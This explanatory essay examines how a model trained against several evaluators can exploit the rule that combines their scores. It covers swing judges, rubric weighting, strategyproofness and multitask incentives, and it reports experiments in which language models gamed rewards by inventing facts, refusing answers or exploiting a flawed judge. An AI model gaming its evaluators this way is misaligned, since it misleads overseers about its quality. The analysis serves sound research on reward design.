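# How an optimizing policy can exploit the aggregation rule among its evaluators

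## What does it mean to exploit an aggregation rule?

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or harmless, so developers then train it on judgments of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate sample answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Newer variants replace the people with AI judges or automatic tests, or have a judge use a rubric, which is a list of criteria the answer should meet.

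Usually several such judgments bear on the same answer, but the training algorithm needs one number. The developer therefore picks an aggregation rule, a function that combines many scores or votes into a single verdict. *EvoLM* (2026), for example, compares five ways of turning a five-judge panel's judgments into a training reward, including score averaging and majority voting. A model trained hard against the combined verdict may learn to get a favorable result by satisfying the evaluators who are easiest to satisfy, or whose votes decide the outcome, and neglecting the others.

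Researchers call the model being trained or selected a policy, meaning a rule for producing responses to prompts. An evaluator, or judge, is anything that scores or votes on a response, such as a reward model, an AI judge or a person. The proxy score is the combined score that training maximizes, and the target quality is what the developer wanted that score to measure.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both raise the proxy score. Reinforcement learning does this by changing the policy. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to a prompt, compares each one's reward with the rest of the group's, and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, any information the aggregation rule discards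 from the individual scores doesn't affect which responses are reinforced or kept.

### The basic rules and one example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines an aggregation rule as a function from a profile, which lists one vote per individual, to a collective decision. The same definition works for the scores s₁, …, sₘ that m evaluators give one response. Some rules use the scores directly, some first turn each score into a pass or a fail, and pairwise majority depends only on which of two responses each evaluator scored higher.

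For example, three judges might score responses out of 10. Response A gets 7, 7 and 7, and response B gets 9, 9 and 1. Response C, which a policy might reach by improving on B, gets 10, 10 and 4. The pass mark in the table is 6, and the weights in the second row are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

| Rule | Definition | A: 7, 7, 7 | B: 9, 9, 1 | C: 10, 10, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₘ) / m | 7 | 6.33 | 8 |
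| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ | 7 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Median | the middle score, in order of size | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Minimum | the lowest score | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Majority of pass votes | pass if more than half the scores reach the mark | pass (3 of 3) | pass (2 of 3) | pass (2 of 3) |
| Unanimity | pass only if every score reaches the mark | pass | fail | fail |
| Pairwise majority | the response that more evaluators score higher wins | – | beats A, 2–1 | beats A, 2–1 |

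A has the higher mean and minimum, but B has the higher median, and two of the three judges prefer it. Under the pass-vote rule, both pass at a mark of 6. At a mark of 8, A fails with all three judges, while B still passes.

C shows that the mean can reward a response that neglects one judge, although B might suggest otherwise. The third judge scores C 3 points below A, but the other two score it 3 points above, so the mean rises from 7 to 8. A policy can therefore neglect a judge under a mean if it gains enough from the others. One remedy is to give the third judge more weight, but with equal weights on the first two, it would need more than half of the total for A to beat C. Another is to subtract a penalty for disagreement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, with λ set by the developer. The variance is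 0 for A and 8 for C, so C scores 8 − 8λ and loses to A once λ exceeds 1/8.

The scores alone do not determine whether A or C is better. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses Pareto dominance, where one response dominates another if it does at least as well on every check and better on at least one. C dominates B, but neither A nor C dominates the other, so any rule that ranks them adds its own trade-off.

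### Three failures that look alike

Optimizing a proxy can go wrong even with a single evaluator. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, an imperfect proxy is unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant.

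*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets the threshold for "poor" by comparison with a base policy, which in its traffic simulation is typical human driving. Autonomous cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps. Highway traffic then ran freely while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true reward fell below what human drivers achieve. The proxy is itself a mean over vehicles, and the policy raised it at the expense of those on the ramps.

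More loosely, reward hacking means raising the proxy score while target quality stays the same or falls. With several evaluators, this can happen in different ways, which need different remedies.

A shared error is a mistake that many evaluators make on the same response. Suppose three reward models overrate long answers and each give 9 to a padded answer worth 5. The mean, median and minimum are all 9 and the vote is unanimous, so no choice among these rules removes the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) formalize this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They write each judge's calibrated score as the sum of the target quality, an offset for that judge on that prompt, and an error that depends on the response. If a response's quality rises by some amount and every judge's error falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. The same scores are therefore equally consistent with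 a good response and with a mediocre one that every judge overrates, and only evidence from outside the panel can distinguish the two.

Correlation among judges also reduces the benefit of averaging them. If m judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces error only as much as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges would. This effective number of votes is 1.8 for nine judges with ρ = 0.5. Optimization makes this worse because a policy can move its outputs far from the reward models' training data, to regions where, as *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes, the models all extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

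In targeting, by contrast, a response wins the combined verdict by satisfying some of the evaluators or criteria and neglecting the rest. No evaluator has to be mistaken. The third judge's 1 for response B may be accurate, but under a majority rule it doesn't change the verdict. The evaluator who matters under that rule is the swing evaluator, whose vote is likely to decide the outcome. If one judge of three will certainly pass a response and another will certainly fail it, further effort helps only if it wins over the remaining judge.

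Yamashita and colleagues produced a very clear case of neglect. Their policy had to assemble a small program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and 60 automatic checks tested it on the numbers 1 to 60. The policy was trained on the share of checks passed. Partway through training, it averaged 98.07% but had a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. Since 33 is the only multiple of both in that range, getting it wrong fails only one check in sixty. No check was faulty, and a fully correct program would have scored higher, so the mean did not reward the omission, but penalized it so lightly that it persisted.

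A single faulty evaluator can also make an aggregation rule exploitable. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes that averaging does not stop a policy from exploiting one reward model that overestimates. Suppose three evaluators give a response worth 5 scores of 5, 5 and 10. Its mean of 6.67 beats that of a response correctly scored 6, 6 and 6, but its median of 5 loses. The median withstands one faulty score, but any two of the three evaluators can determine it by agreeing, which is how B won.

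An evaluator, rather than the policy, can also manipulate the result by misreporting, which means submitting a score other than the one they believe while the response stays fixed. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in which one evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Honest reports average 5. By reporting 0 instead, the first evaluator lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. The median is 6 either way. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter ever gains by misreporting a preference. The median is strategyproof here, provided each evaluator only wants to bring the result closer to their own true rating.

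So the median is strategyproof in this setting, but B still beats A on it. Strategyproofness protects against dishonest judges, but a response can still win by winning over two honest ones. Dishonest judges may also be the lesser concern in much of AI training. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider strategyproofness less pressing when there are extremely many possible responses and the output is a scoring function instead of a single winner.

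The judges' scores only partly show what went wrong. Judges that share an error can agree closely, while targeting usually produces a visible split in the scores. But a single low score looks the same whether the judge honestly disagrees or is misreporting its assessment.

### Judges on a panel, criteria in a rubric

The arithmetic of A, B and C would be the same if the three judges were criteria called "accuracy", "clarity" and "safety". Conitzer and colleagues allow for this by treating principles as voters, each of which can rank or otherwise evaluate a system's outputs. Results from voting theory also apply to criteria. By Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem applies equally to a single decision maker's several criteria.

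For rubrics, the important division is between compensatory and conjunctive rules. Under a compensatory rule, such as a weighted sum, a gain on one criterion offsets a failure on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a medical response can miss the critical decision and recover the lost points with easier advice. A model trained on a weighted sum replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

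A conjunctive rule gives credit only when the response meets every criterion in a group. If qᵢ is 1 when the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, the group's verdict is the product of its qᵢ, so one failed criterion makes it zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines this kind of rule with a weighted sum, which it multiplies by zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them.

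Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total score. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the average score a judge gives to responses that satisfy it, minus the average for responses that don't. A criterion's influence on the total is its weight times its gain, so at equal weights, criteria with larger gains count for more. With the model Mistral-7B as judge, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a variance of 86.2, so a criterion one standard deviation above the mean has about two and a half times the influence of an equally weighted criterion one standard deviation below it. Equalizing the gains with the help of the true labels reduced the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion.

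### Compromise or exploit?

Many legitimate decisions leave someone on the losing side, and reasonable rules differ on who that should be. *Voting Methods* describes an election with 21 voters and four candidates in which three rules pick different winners, though nobody has exploited any of them. One candidate has the most first-place votes although 13 voters rank that candidate last, another beats every rival head-to-head, and a third wins on a points system that counts every place in the rankings.

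Whether B's victory is an exploit depends on the target quality. If the judges are three readers with different tastes in fiction, the 1 reflects a preference, and outvoting that reader may be fair. If they are reviewing a program and the third has found a security hole, the 1 reflects a defect that the other two missed. If the third judge is instead a rubric line requiring the answer to tell the user to go to a hospital, B has failed even if it is well written.

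*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) offers a way to sort such cases by the role of the human evaluators. They may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as a representative group. On the extension model, B's win is legitimate only if the designers would endorse it, and the designers are free to overrule it.

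On the evidence model, the usual defence of majorities is Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority is more reliable than any single voter if voters are independently right more than half the time. Optimization weakens this defence. Best-of-n keeps a response because two judges approved it, so it favours responses that two judges approved by mistake.

Majority rule fits best with the authority model. Coyne observes that even under this model, the case for binding the losers is stronger when they vote on many issues and have other chances to be in the majority. A policy evaluated by the same panel on every prompt could leave the same person outvoted every time.

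Majority rule maximizes total benefit if everyone has the same amount at stake. Otherwise, votes should count in proportion to stakes, according to a result of Brighouse and Fleurbaey reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the scores are comparable benefits, then in a move from A to B two people gain 2 points each and the third loses 6, so the stake-weighted vote goes to A. In a move from A to C, two people gain 3 each and the third loses 3, so C wins. C is therefore a defensible compromise among people who merely disagree, and B is a poor one, but both are exploits if the third score stands for a safety requirement.

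We can't tell from the scores alone which of these situations holds. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which deals with labels for hateful and offensive posts, concedes that a 2–1 split could come from one annotator misreading the post. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, make the converse point that a single combined score cannot distinguish an invalid losing response from a valid one. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses to culturally loaded prompts as acceptable or not, with three participants and three responses per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, and a rule that keeps one winner would discard the others. That count is limited evidence of distinct, valid viewpoints, because participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw, and independent random judgments at that rate would produce the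 same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The case for valid disagreement therefore has to rest on the reasons participants wrote down.

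## When does it pay to win over some evaluators instead of improving on every criterion?

A policy gains from winning over one evaluator only as much as that evaluator's approval raises the combined reward. Under a weighted sum, that increase is fixed, while under a voting rule it depends on how the other evaluators are likely to vote.

Suppose each evaluator either approves or rejects a response, evaluator i approves with probability pᵢ, and the votes are independent. The expected reward R then splits into two cases:

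E[R] = pᵢ × E[R when i approves] + (1 − pᵢ) × E[R when i rejects]

Neither expectation on the right depends on pᵢ, so the expected reward rises with pᵢ at a rate equal to the difference between them. This difference is the marginal reward for winning over evaluator i.

Under a weighted sum, the marginal reward from evaluator i is its weight wᵢ, whatever the others do. Under a majority rule that pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, evaluator i changes the reward only when the other votes split evenly, so the marginal reward is the probability of an even split. Under unanimity, i's approval matters only when all the others approve, so the marginal reward is the product of their approval probabilities.

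Suppose five judges independently approve with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Under majority rule, the middle judge decides the outcome when exactly two of the other four approve. Usually this happens because the two judges at 0.9 approve and the two at 0.1 reject, which has probability 0.9⁴ = 0.656. Including the other combinations, the middle judge is decisive with probability 0.689.

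| Judge's chance of approving | Mean | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (two judges) | 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.0045 |
| 0.5 (one judge) | 0.2 | 0.689 | 0.0081 |
| 0.1 (two judges) | 0.2 | 0.455 | 0.0405 |

Under majority rule, a policy gains most by winning over the swing evaluator. Under unanimity, it gains most by winning over a resistant evaluator, but the gain is only about 0.04 because the other four seldom all approve.

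Game theorists use the same quantity to measure voting power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes the Banzhaf index as the probability that a voter is critical when all coalitions of voters are equally likely. This sets every p to 1/2 and gives each of five equal judges an index of 6/16, or 0.375. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) allow the probabilities to differ and show that the resulting weighted index is the derivative of the expected outcome with respect to pᵢ, which is the marginal reward above.

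A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is instead the fraction of all possible orders of joining a coalition, weighted equally, in which that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each of five equal judges has an index of 1/5. Averaging a voter's chance of casting the decisive vote over a shared p that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 gives the same answer.

Both indices describe a rule before any response has been judged, so they don't capture the difference between the middle judge and the others. They do show when weights are misleading. If three judges have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and a response needs more than half the total weight, any two of them can pass it, so the third judge has as much power as either of the others despite having half the weight. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first judge decides alone.

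### Counting effort in log-odds

Equal increases in a judge's probability of approval take different amounts of effort depending on the starting point. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 requires eliminating nine tenths of the remaining rejections, while going from 0.50 to 0.59 requires eliminating fewer than a fifth. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better measure of effort, though still a rough one, because language models compute their word probabilities from scores on a similar scale. Multiplying the odds of approval by 1.5 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.9 to 0.93 or from 0.1 to 0.14.

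For small steps, p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of log-odds. Multiplying each marginal reward by this factor gives the return on effort:

| Judge's chance of approving | Mean | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (two judges) | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 (one judge) | 0.050 | 0.172 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 (two judges) | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.0036 |

Now the middle judge gives the largest return even under the mean, 2.8 times that of any other judge. Under majority rule, that ratio rises to 4.2. Under unanimity, the resistant judges still give the largest return. This holds generally, because the return from judge i is the chance that everyone approves times (1 − pᵢ). But the largest return under unanimity is 1/47 of the largest under majority rule.

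Schools are a real example of the incentive under a mean. Judging a school by how many students reach a proficiency mark gives every student equal weight, but the school gains most from those near the mark. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) studied Chicago schools after a 1996 district reform and the federal No Child Left Behind law in 2002. Reading and math scores rose noticeably among students in the middle of the distribution but not among the least advantaged. Evidence of gains among the most advantaged students was mixed, as Neal and Schanzenbach's 2007 working paper had reported.

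Presidential candidates in the United States are in a situation closer to the majority version. *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model* (Lake, 1979) found that candidates with equal budgets who want to maximize their chance of winning do best, at least locally, by spending in proportion to each voter's Banzhaf index. Strömberg's *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* found that candidates should spend more in states that are likely to decide the Electoral College and also have very close contests, which resembles multiplying decisiveness by p(1 − p). *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (Strömberg, 2008) reports a correlation of 0.9 between the model's campaign visits and the real ones in both 2000 and 2004.

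The choice between a mean and a majority has a parallel in legislative elections. Snyder (1989), in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources*, compares parties that maximize their expected number of seats with parties that maximize their chance of a majority, and finds that the two goals can lead to qualitatively different behavior.

### How the training algorithm changes the signal

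Training algorithms can strengthen a weak signal by rescaling rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that, with pass/fail rewards in an idealized setting, this amounts to maximizing the arcsine of √P, where P is the chance of a pass. This objective divides the gradient of P by √(P(1 − P)).

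In the five-judge example, P is 0.5 under majority and about 0.004 under unanimity. Rescaling reduces the ratio between the two rules' best returns from 47 to 6. It doesn't change which judge is most worth winning over on a given prompt, because it multiplies every judge's return by the same number.

The idealization also leaves out a practical problem. If GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt, there is about a 97% chance that none of them passes all five judges. All eight then get the same reward, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. Under majority rule, the chance of eight identical verdicts is below 1%. Yamashita and colleagues had this problem with their FizzBuzz program. When they rewarded only programs that passed every check, GRPO never reached a 90% chance of producing a correct program within 512,000 samples.

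Under a mean, the difficulty is balancing the rewards. *GDPO* (2026) describes the usual approach to several rewards as adding them up and applying GRPO to the total. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to convert symbolic music into programs, points out that high-variance components can then dominate. A yes/no vote has variance p(1 − p), so the middle judge has the highest variance here. Both papers address this by normalizing each reward separately before adding. In the example, this reduces the middle judge's advantage from 2.8 times to about 1.7 times.

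### After the swing evaluator is won

As the policy improves, the gains from further effort change differently under the mean than under the majority rule. Suppose training raises the first three judges to 0.99 and leaves the resistant two at 0.1. Further effort then raises the mean at a rate of 0.018 per unit of log-odds when spent on a resistant judge, but only 0.002 when spent on a judge already won over. Under the mean, the policy therefore gains most by working on the resistant judges.

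Under majority rule, each resistant judge is now decisive only 2.6% of the time, down from 46%. Effort on a resistant judge yields 0.0024, while effort on one of the three supporters still yields 0.0079, so the policy does better to secure the supporters it has than to try to win over more judges.

Marichal and Mathonet calculate how much one voter's approval changes the value of another's when three voters decide by majority rule. The change is 1 − 2p, where p is the third voter's chance of approving. If the third voter will probably approve, the change is negative, so winning over one of the first two voters makes the other's approval less valuable. Under unanimity the change is p, which is never negative, so each approval makes the next more valuable.

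A calculation with fixed prices gives the same picture. Suppose that satisfying the five judges costs a policy 1, 1, 2, 6 and 10, where cost could mean training steps or quality given up elsewhere. The cheapest majority costs 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and all five judges cost 20. How much the policy spends depends on V, the value of a full reward:

| Rule | What the policy does as V rises |
|---|---|
| Majority | satisfies the three cheapest judges once V exceeds 4, and never a fourth |
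| Unanimity | satisfies nobody until V exceeds 20, then all five |
| Mean of pass votes | satisfies two judges above 5, three above 10, four above 30 and all five above 50 |

For V between 10 and 30, the policy neglects the same two judges under a mean as under a majority. A larger reward can correct this under a mean, but under a majority no reward is large enough to make the fourth judge worth satisfying. These totals assume that satisfying one judge makes it neither easier nor harder to satisfy another. If the judges want incompatible things, majority voting can also cycle, so that every response loses to some other response.

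### Agents who are paid for several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this kind of neglect in employment contracts. In their model, an agent, such as an employee, divides effort among tasks. A principal, such as an employer, sees only noisy measures of the results and pays a wage that rises linearly with them. The agent adds effort to each task until the pay for a little more just offsets the added burden. If that burden depends only on total effort, any task that pays less than another for extra effort gets none.

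Their main example is paying teachers by test scores. If tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, stronger incentives lead teachers to spend less time on what the tests miss. Stronger test-based pay becomes more attractive if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, and less attractive if the two compete for time.

It may even be best to leave a good measure out of the contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home contractor whose punctuality the owner can measure but whose care the owner can't. If the job is worthless without that care, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage. This works because the contractor will do some work without any incentive and will divide that work between tasks as the owner asks. In reinforcement learning, a constant reward has no such benefit because it doesn't change the policy. The closest equivalent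 is to train less hard on the measured reward and rely more on the policy's existing behavior.

In these examples, the neglected task is one that nobody can measure well. Under majority rule, a policy can also neglect a criterion that a judge measures accurately, because that judge's vote doesn't change the outcome once three other judges are sure to approve.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI training. Wang and Huang assume that a policy has a fixed budget of effort, that quality has more dimensions than the evaluation covers, and that each dimension improves only with effort directed at it. Under these assumptions, an uncovered dimension never gets more effort than the designer would choose, and typically gets less. They also propose a distortion index, which is a dimension's effective weight for the policy divided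 by the weight the designer gives it. For a reward model, a developer can estimate the effective weight from the model's gradients before deployment.

The index is useful for comparing dimensions, but Wang and Huang go too far when they treat every covered dimension with an index above 1 as getting too much effort. Multiplying every effective weight by ten would raise all the indices without changing how the policy divides its effort. The policy can still neglect a dimension with an index of 1.05 if another has an index of 5.

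Experiments support the underlying claim that policies move towards behaviour that earns more reward. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies, each against only one of two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Neither reward model checked facts, but the Qwen one gave higher scores for confident details and the Llama one for displays of diligence. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, policies trained on the Qwen model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained on the Llama model did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%.

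Neither reward model penalized agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither gave extra reward for it. This tendency barely changed, so the lack of a penalty was not enough to increase it. Overall, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in separately measured quality. Each policy faced only one reward model, so these results are evidence that policies follow marginal rewards, but they do not test how policies respond to votes. Training experiments that change only the rule for combining rubric criteria test that more directly.

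### When real improvement is the cheaper option

Wang and Huang assume that each kind of effort improves only one dimension, which rules out the possibility that a single skill may please several judges. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) build their model around this possibility. For example, a student can raise both the test score and the homework score by studying, or raise each one separately by cheating on the test and copying the homework. The teacher sees the two scores but not how the student earned them.

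Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score alone. Cheating and copying are each the fastest way to raise one score, but the student would need 2/3 of an hour of each, or 4/3 hours in all, to match an hour of studying on both. If the two scores have equal weight, studying is the better use of time. The same is true for any test weight between 1/3 and 2/3, provided scores rise in direct proportion to effort. If all the weight is on the test, the student does better to cheat.

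If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, the student could gain as much from 40 minutes of shortcuts. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no monotone rule could then get the student to study. Under a monotone rule, in their sense, the result never falls when all the scores rise, and there is always at least one score the student can raise to improve it. They also prove that if any monotone rule can induce a given pattern of effort, some weighted sum of the scores can too.

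This limits what a developer can expect from a cleverer aggregation rule. If raising all the judges' scores together takes less effort through shortcuts than through real quality, the developer needs judges who are harder to fool. Otherwise, a weighted sum can be enough, provided the developer knows how much effort each route takes well enough to choose the weights.

The theorem fits votes imperfectly because it assumes that effort has constant or diminishing returns. When approval probability follows log-odds, returns increase below 0.5, which is where the resistant judges are. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies a setting closer to voting, in which agents only need to pass a classifier with reasonably high probability and may not fully know how it works.

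Shared skills also change the five-judge example. Suppose a general improvement raises all five judges' log-odds equally, while a trick works on only one judge. Summed over the five judges, the return on the general improvement is 0.336 under majority rule, 0.122 under the mean and 0.010 under unanimity. For a trick aimed at the judge with the highest return to do better for the same effort, it must move that judge more than 2.0 times as far as the general improvement does under majority rule, 2.4 times under the mean and 2.8 times under unanimity. Majority rule is therefore the easiest of the three to exploit in this way, though not by a wide margin.

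### Correlated votes and limited exploration

The derivation assumed independent votes, but correlation can make the swing evaluator more or less important. If the two friendly judges always vote alike, and the two resistant judges do too, the middle judge is decisive with probability 0.82 instead of 0.69. If all four other judges always voted alike, the middle judge would never be decisive. Correlation can also strengthen the signal under a unanimity rule, since voting in those two pairs raises the chance that all five judges approve from 0.4% to 4.5%.

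The calculation also treats every improvement as available to the policy, but a policy can only learn from responses it produces. Davis and Recht note that no refinement of the training algorithm helps if the model never generates a correct answer. Similarly, a policy can't learn a shortcut it never produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a judge built to accept any answer that isn't in the box where final answers belong. One policy, prepared by earlier fine-tuning, began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Another policy, without that fine-tuning, produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit the flaw.

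Best-of-n has the same limitation. With the five independent judges above, a developer would need about 170 draws for an even chance of getting a response that all five approve.

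## Does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply to a policy that is being judged?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under almost any voting rule, some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting a preference. A policy in training normally produces the responses that evaluators vote on and doesn't vote itself, so the theorem doesn't show that the policy can exploit the rule. A rule the theorem doesn't cover can still be easy for a policy to exploit. The theorem does matter when evaluators have a stake in what the policy learns, and misreporting is also a problem when the policy itself votes.

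### The theorem and why it holds

The Borda count is a simple rule under which a misreport can pay. With four options, it gives 3 points to each voter's first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Suppose three voters honestly rank four responses like this:

| Voter | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | d |
| 2 | b | a | c | d |
| 3 | b | a | d | c |

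Response b wins 8 points to 7. Voter 1 prefers a and can make it win by reporting the ranking a, c, d, b. This takes 2 points from b, so a wins 7 to 6. The example is fairly close to AI practice, since Conitzer and colleagues note that some standard approaches to RLHF implicitly use the Borda count.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then either one voter always gets their favorite of the possible winners (a dictatorship), or some voter can gain by misreporting their preferences in some situation. The theorem doesn't establish how common such situations are or how much the voter gains.

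Replacing rankings with scores doesn't avoid the theorem's conclusion either. Gibbard derived the result from a broader theorem about any procedure in which people's actions determine an outcome. If at least three outcomes are possible and no one is a dictator, the procedure can't guarantee that every person, whatever their preferences, has an action that is best regardless of what the others do. This applies to a panel of judges that scores responses out of 10 and keeps the winner, provided it meets those two conditions.

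The proof is easiest to follow with two voters. Once voter 1's ballot is fixed, the options that voter 2 can still make win form voter 2's menu. If voter 2 never gains by misreporting, the winner must be voter 2's true favorite on the menu. Under a strategyproof rule, an option that both voters rank first must win if it can win at all. Voter 1's favorite, x, is therefore always on the menu, and it turns out that nothing else in voter 1's ranking affects the menu.

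Suppose the menu contains x and y but not z. Let voter 1 rank x first, z second and y third, and let voter 2 rank z first and y second. Voter 2 can't get z, so y wins. But if voter 1 had ranked z first, z would have topped both ballots and won, and voter 1 prefers z to y. Under a strategyproof rule, the menu must therefore contain either x alone or every possible winner. A similar argument shows that it can't switch between these two sizes when voter 1's favorite changes. If the menu always contains one option, voter 1 is a dictator, and if it always contains every possible winner, voter 2 is.

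The argument fails when there are only two options. For example, the rule "a wins unless both voters choose b" is strategyproof, and neither voter is a dictator.

### Honest judges don't prevent targeting

The theorem concerns a voter who changes a ballot while the options stay fixed, whereas in training the response changes while the evaluators keep the same standards. Response a would also win the Borda count, by 8 to 7, if the policy revised it so that voter 2 honestly ranked it above b. A guarantee against misreporting does not apply to that revision, whether it is a real improvement or a trick that works on voter 2.

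Majority voting between two options shows the difference clearly. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, explains why it gives voters no reason to lie: a false vote can change the result only from the option the voter prefers to the one they like less. Consider again response A, which three judges score 7, 7 and 7, and response B, which they score 9, 9 and 1. The third judge prefers A, and voting for B would only add to B's majority. The other two are already getting what they want. So all three judges vote honestly, and B wins anyway. (If the winner then has to face a third response, three outcomes are possible and the theorem applies again.)

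Another way to avoid the theorem is to restrict voters' preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and, on each side of a voter's favorite, the voter likes options less the further away they are. An evaluator who wants the panel's rating of a response to be as close as possible to their own has single-peaked preferences. If the panel uses the median, an evaluator whose rating is below the median can change the result only by reporting a number above the median, which moves the result further from their own rating. The reverse holds for an evaluator whose rating is above the median. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, add that with an odd number of voters, the median option beats every other option head-to-head.

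Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found a family of such rules. He assumed that voters have single-peaked preferences and report only their favorite. A rule that is strategyproof, treats voters alike and is efficient must be a median of the voters' ballots and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. Economists call the fixed ballots phantom voters. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects this description with others based on winning coalitions.

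Phantom voters give a developer a good deal of choice. With three judges, phantoms at 0 and 10 leave the median as it is, but two phantoms at 0 turn it into the minimum. For B, the five ballots are then 0, 0, 1, 9 and 9, and the middle one is 1. The minimum and the median are therefore both strategyproof for ratings, but they disagree about A and B. The mean and a weighted sum, which aren't strategyproof, can disagree about them too:

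| Rule | Can an evaluator gain by misreporting a rating? | Higher-rated response |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | no | A |
| Median | no | B |
| Mean | yes | A |
| Weighted sum (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | yes | B |

Whether a rule is strategyproof therefore has no bearing on whether B can win under it. A developer who worries about both dishonest judges and targeting has to check for each separately.

Strategyproofness is still worth having if judges might lie. In the earlier example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator lowers the mean by reporting 0 instead of an honest 3. The other two, who honestly gave a 6, could then each report 9, which would bring the mean to the 6 they wanted but leave none of the three ratings honest. Conitzer and colleagues note that evaluators may have less incentive to misreport if they don't know the rule or each other's preferences, but that developers often can't guarantee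 this.

The median's guarantee also covers only the rating of a single response, so evaluators who care about which response wins can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose a developer uses best-of-n and keeps the response with the highest median. One judge honestly gives response D a 7 and response E a 6. The other two give D a 5 and a 9, and both give E an 8. E wins with a median of 8 to D's 7. But if the first judge gives D a 10 instead, D's median rises to 9 and D wins, as that judge prefers.

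### Labelers who want to steer the policy

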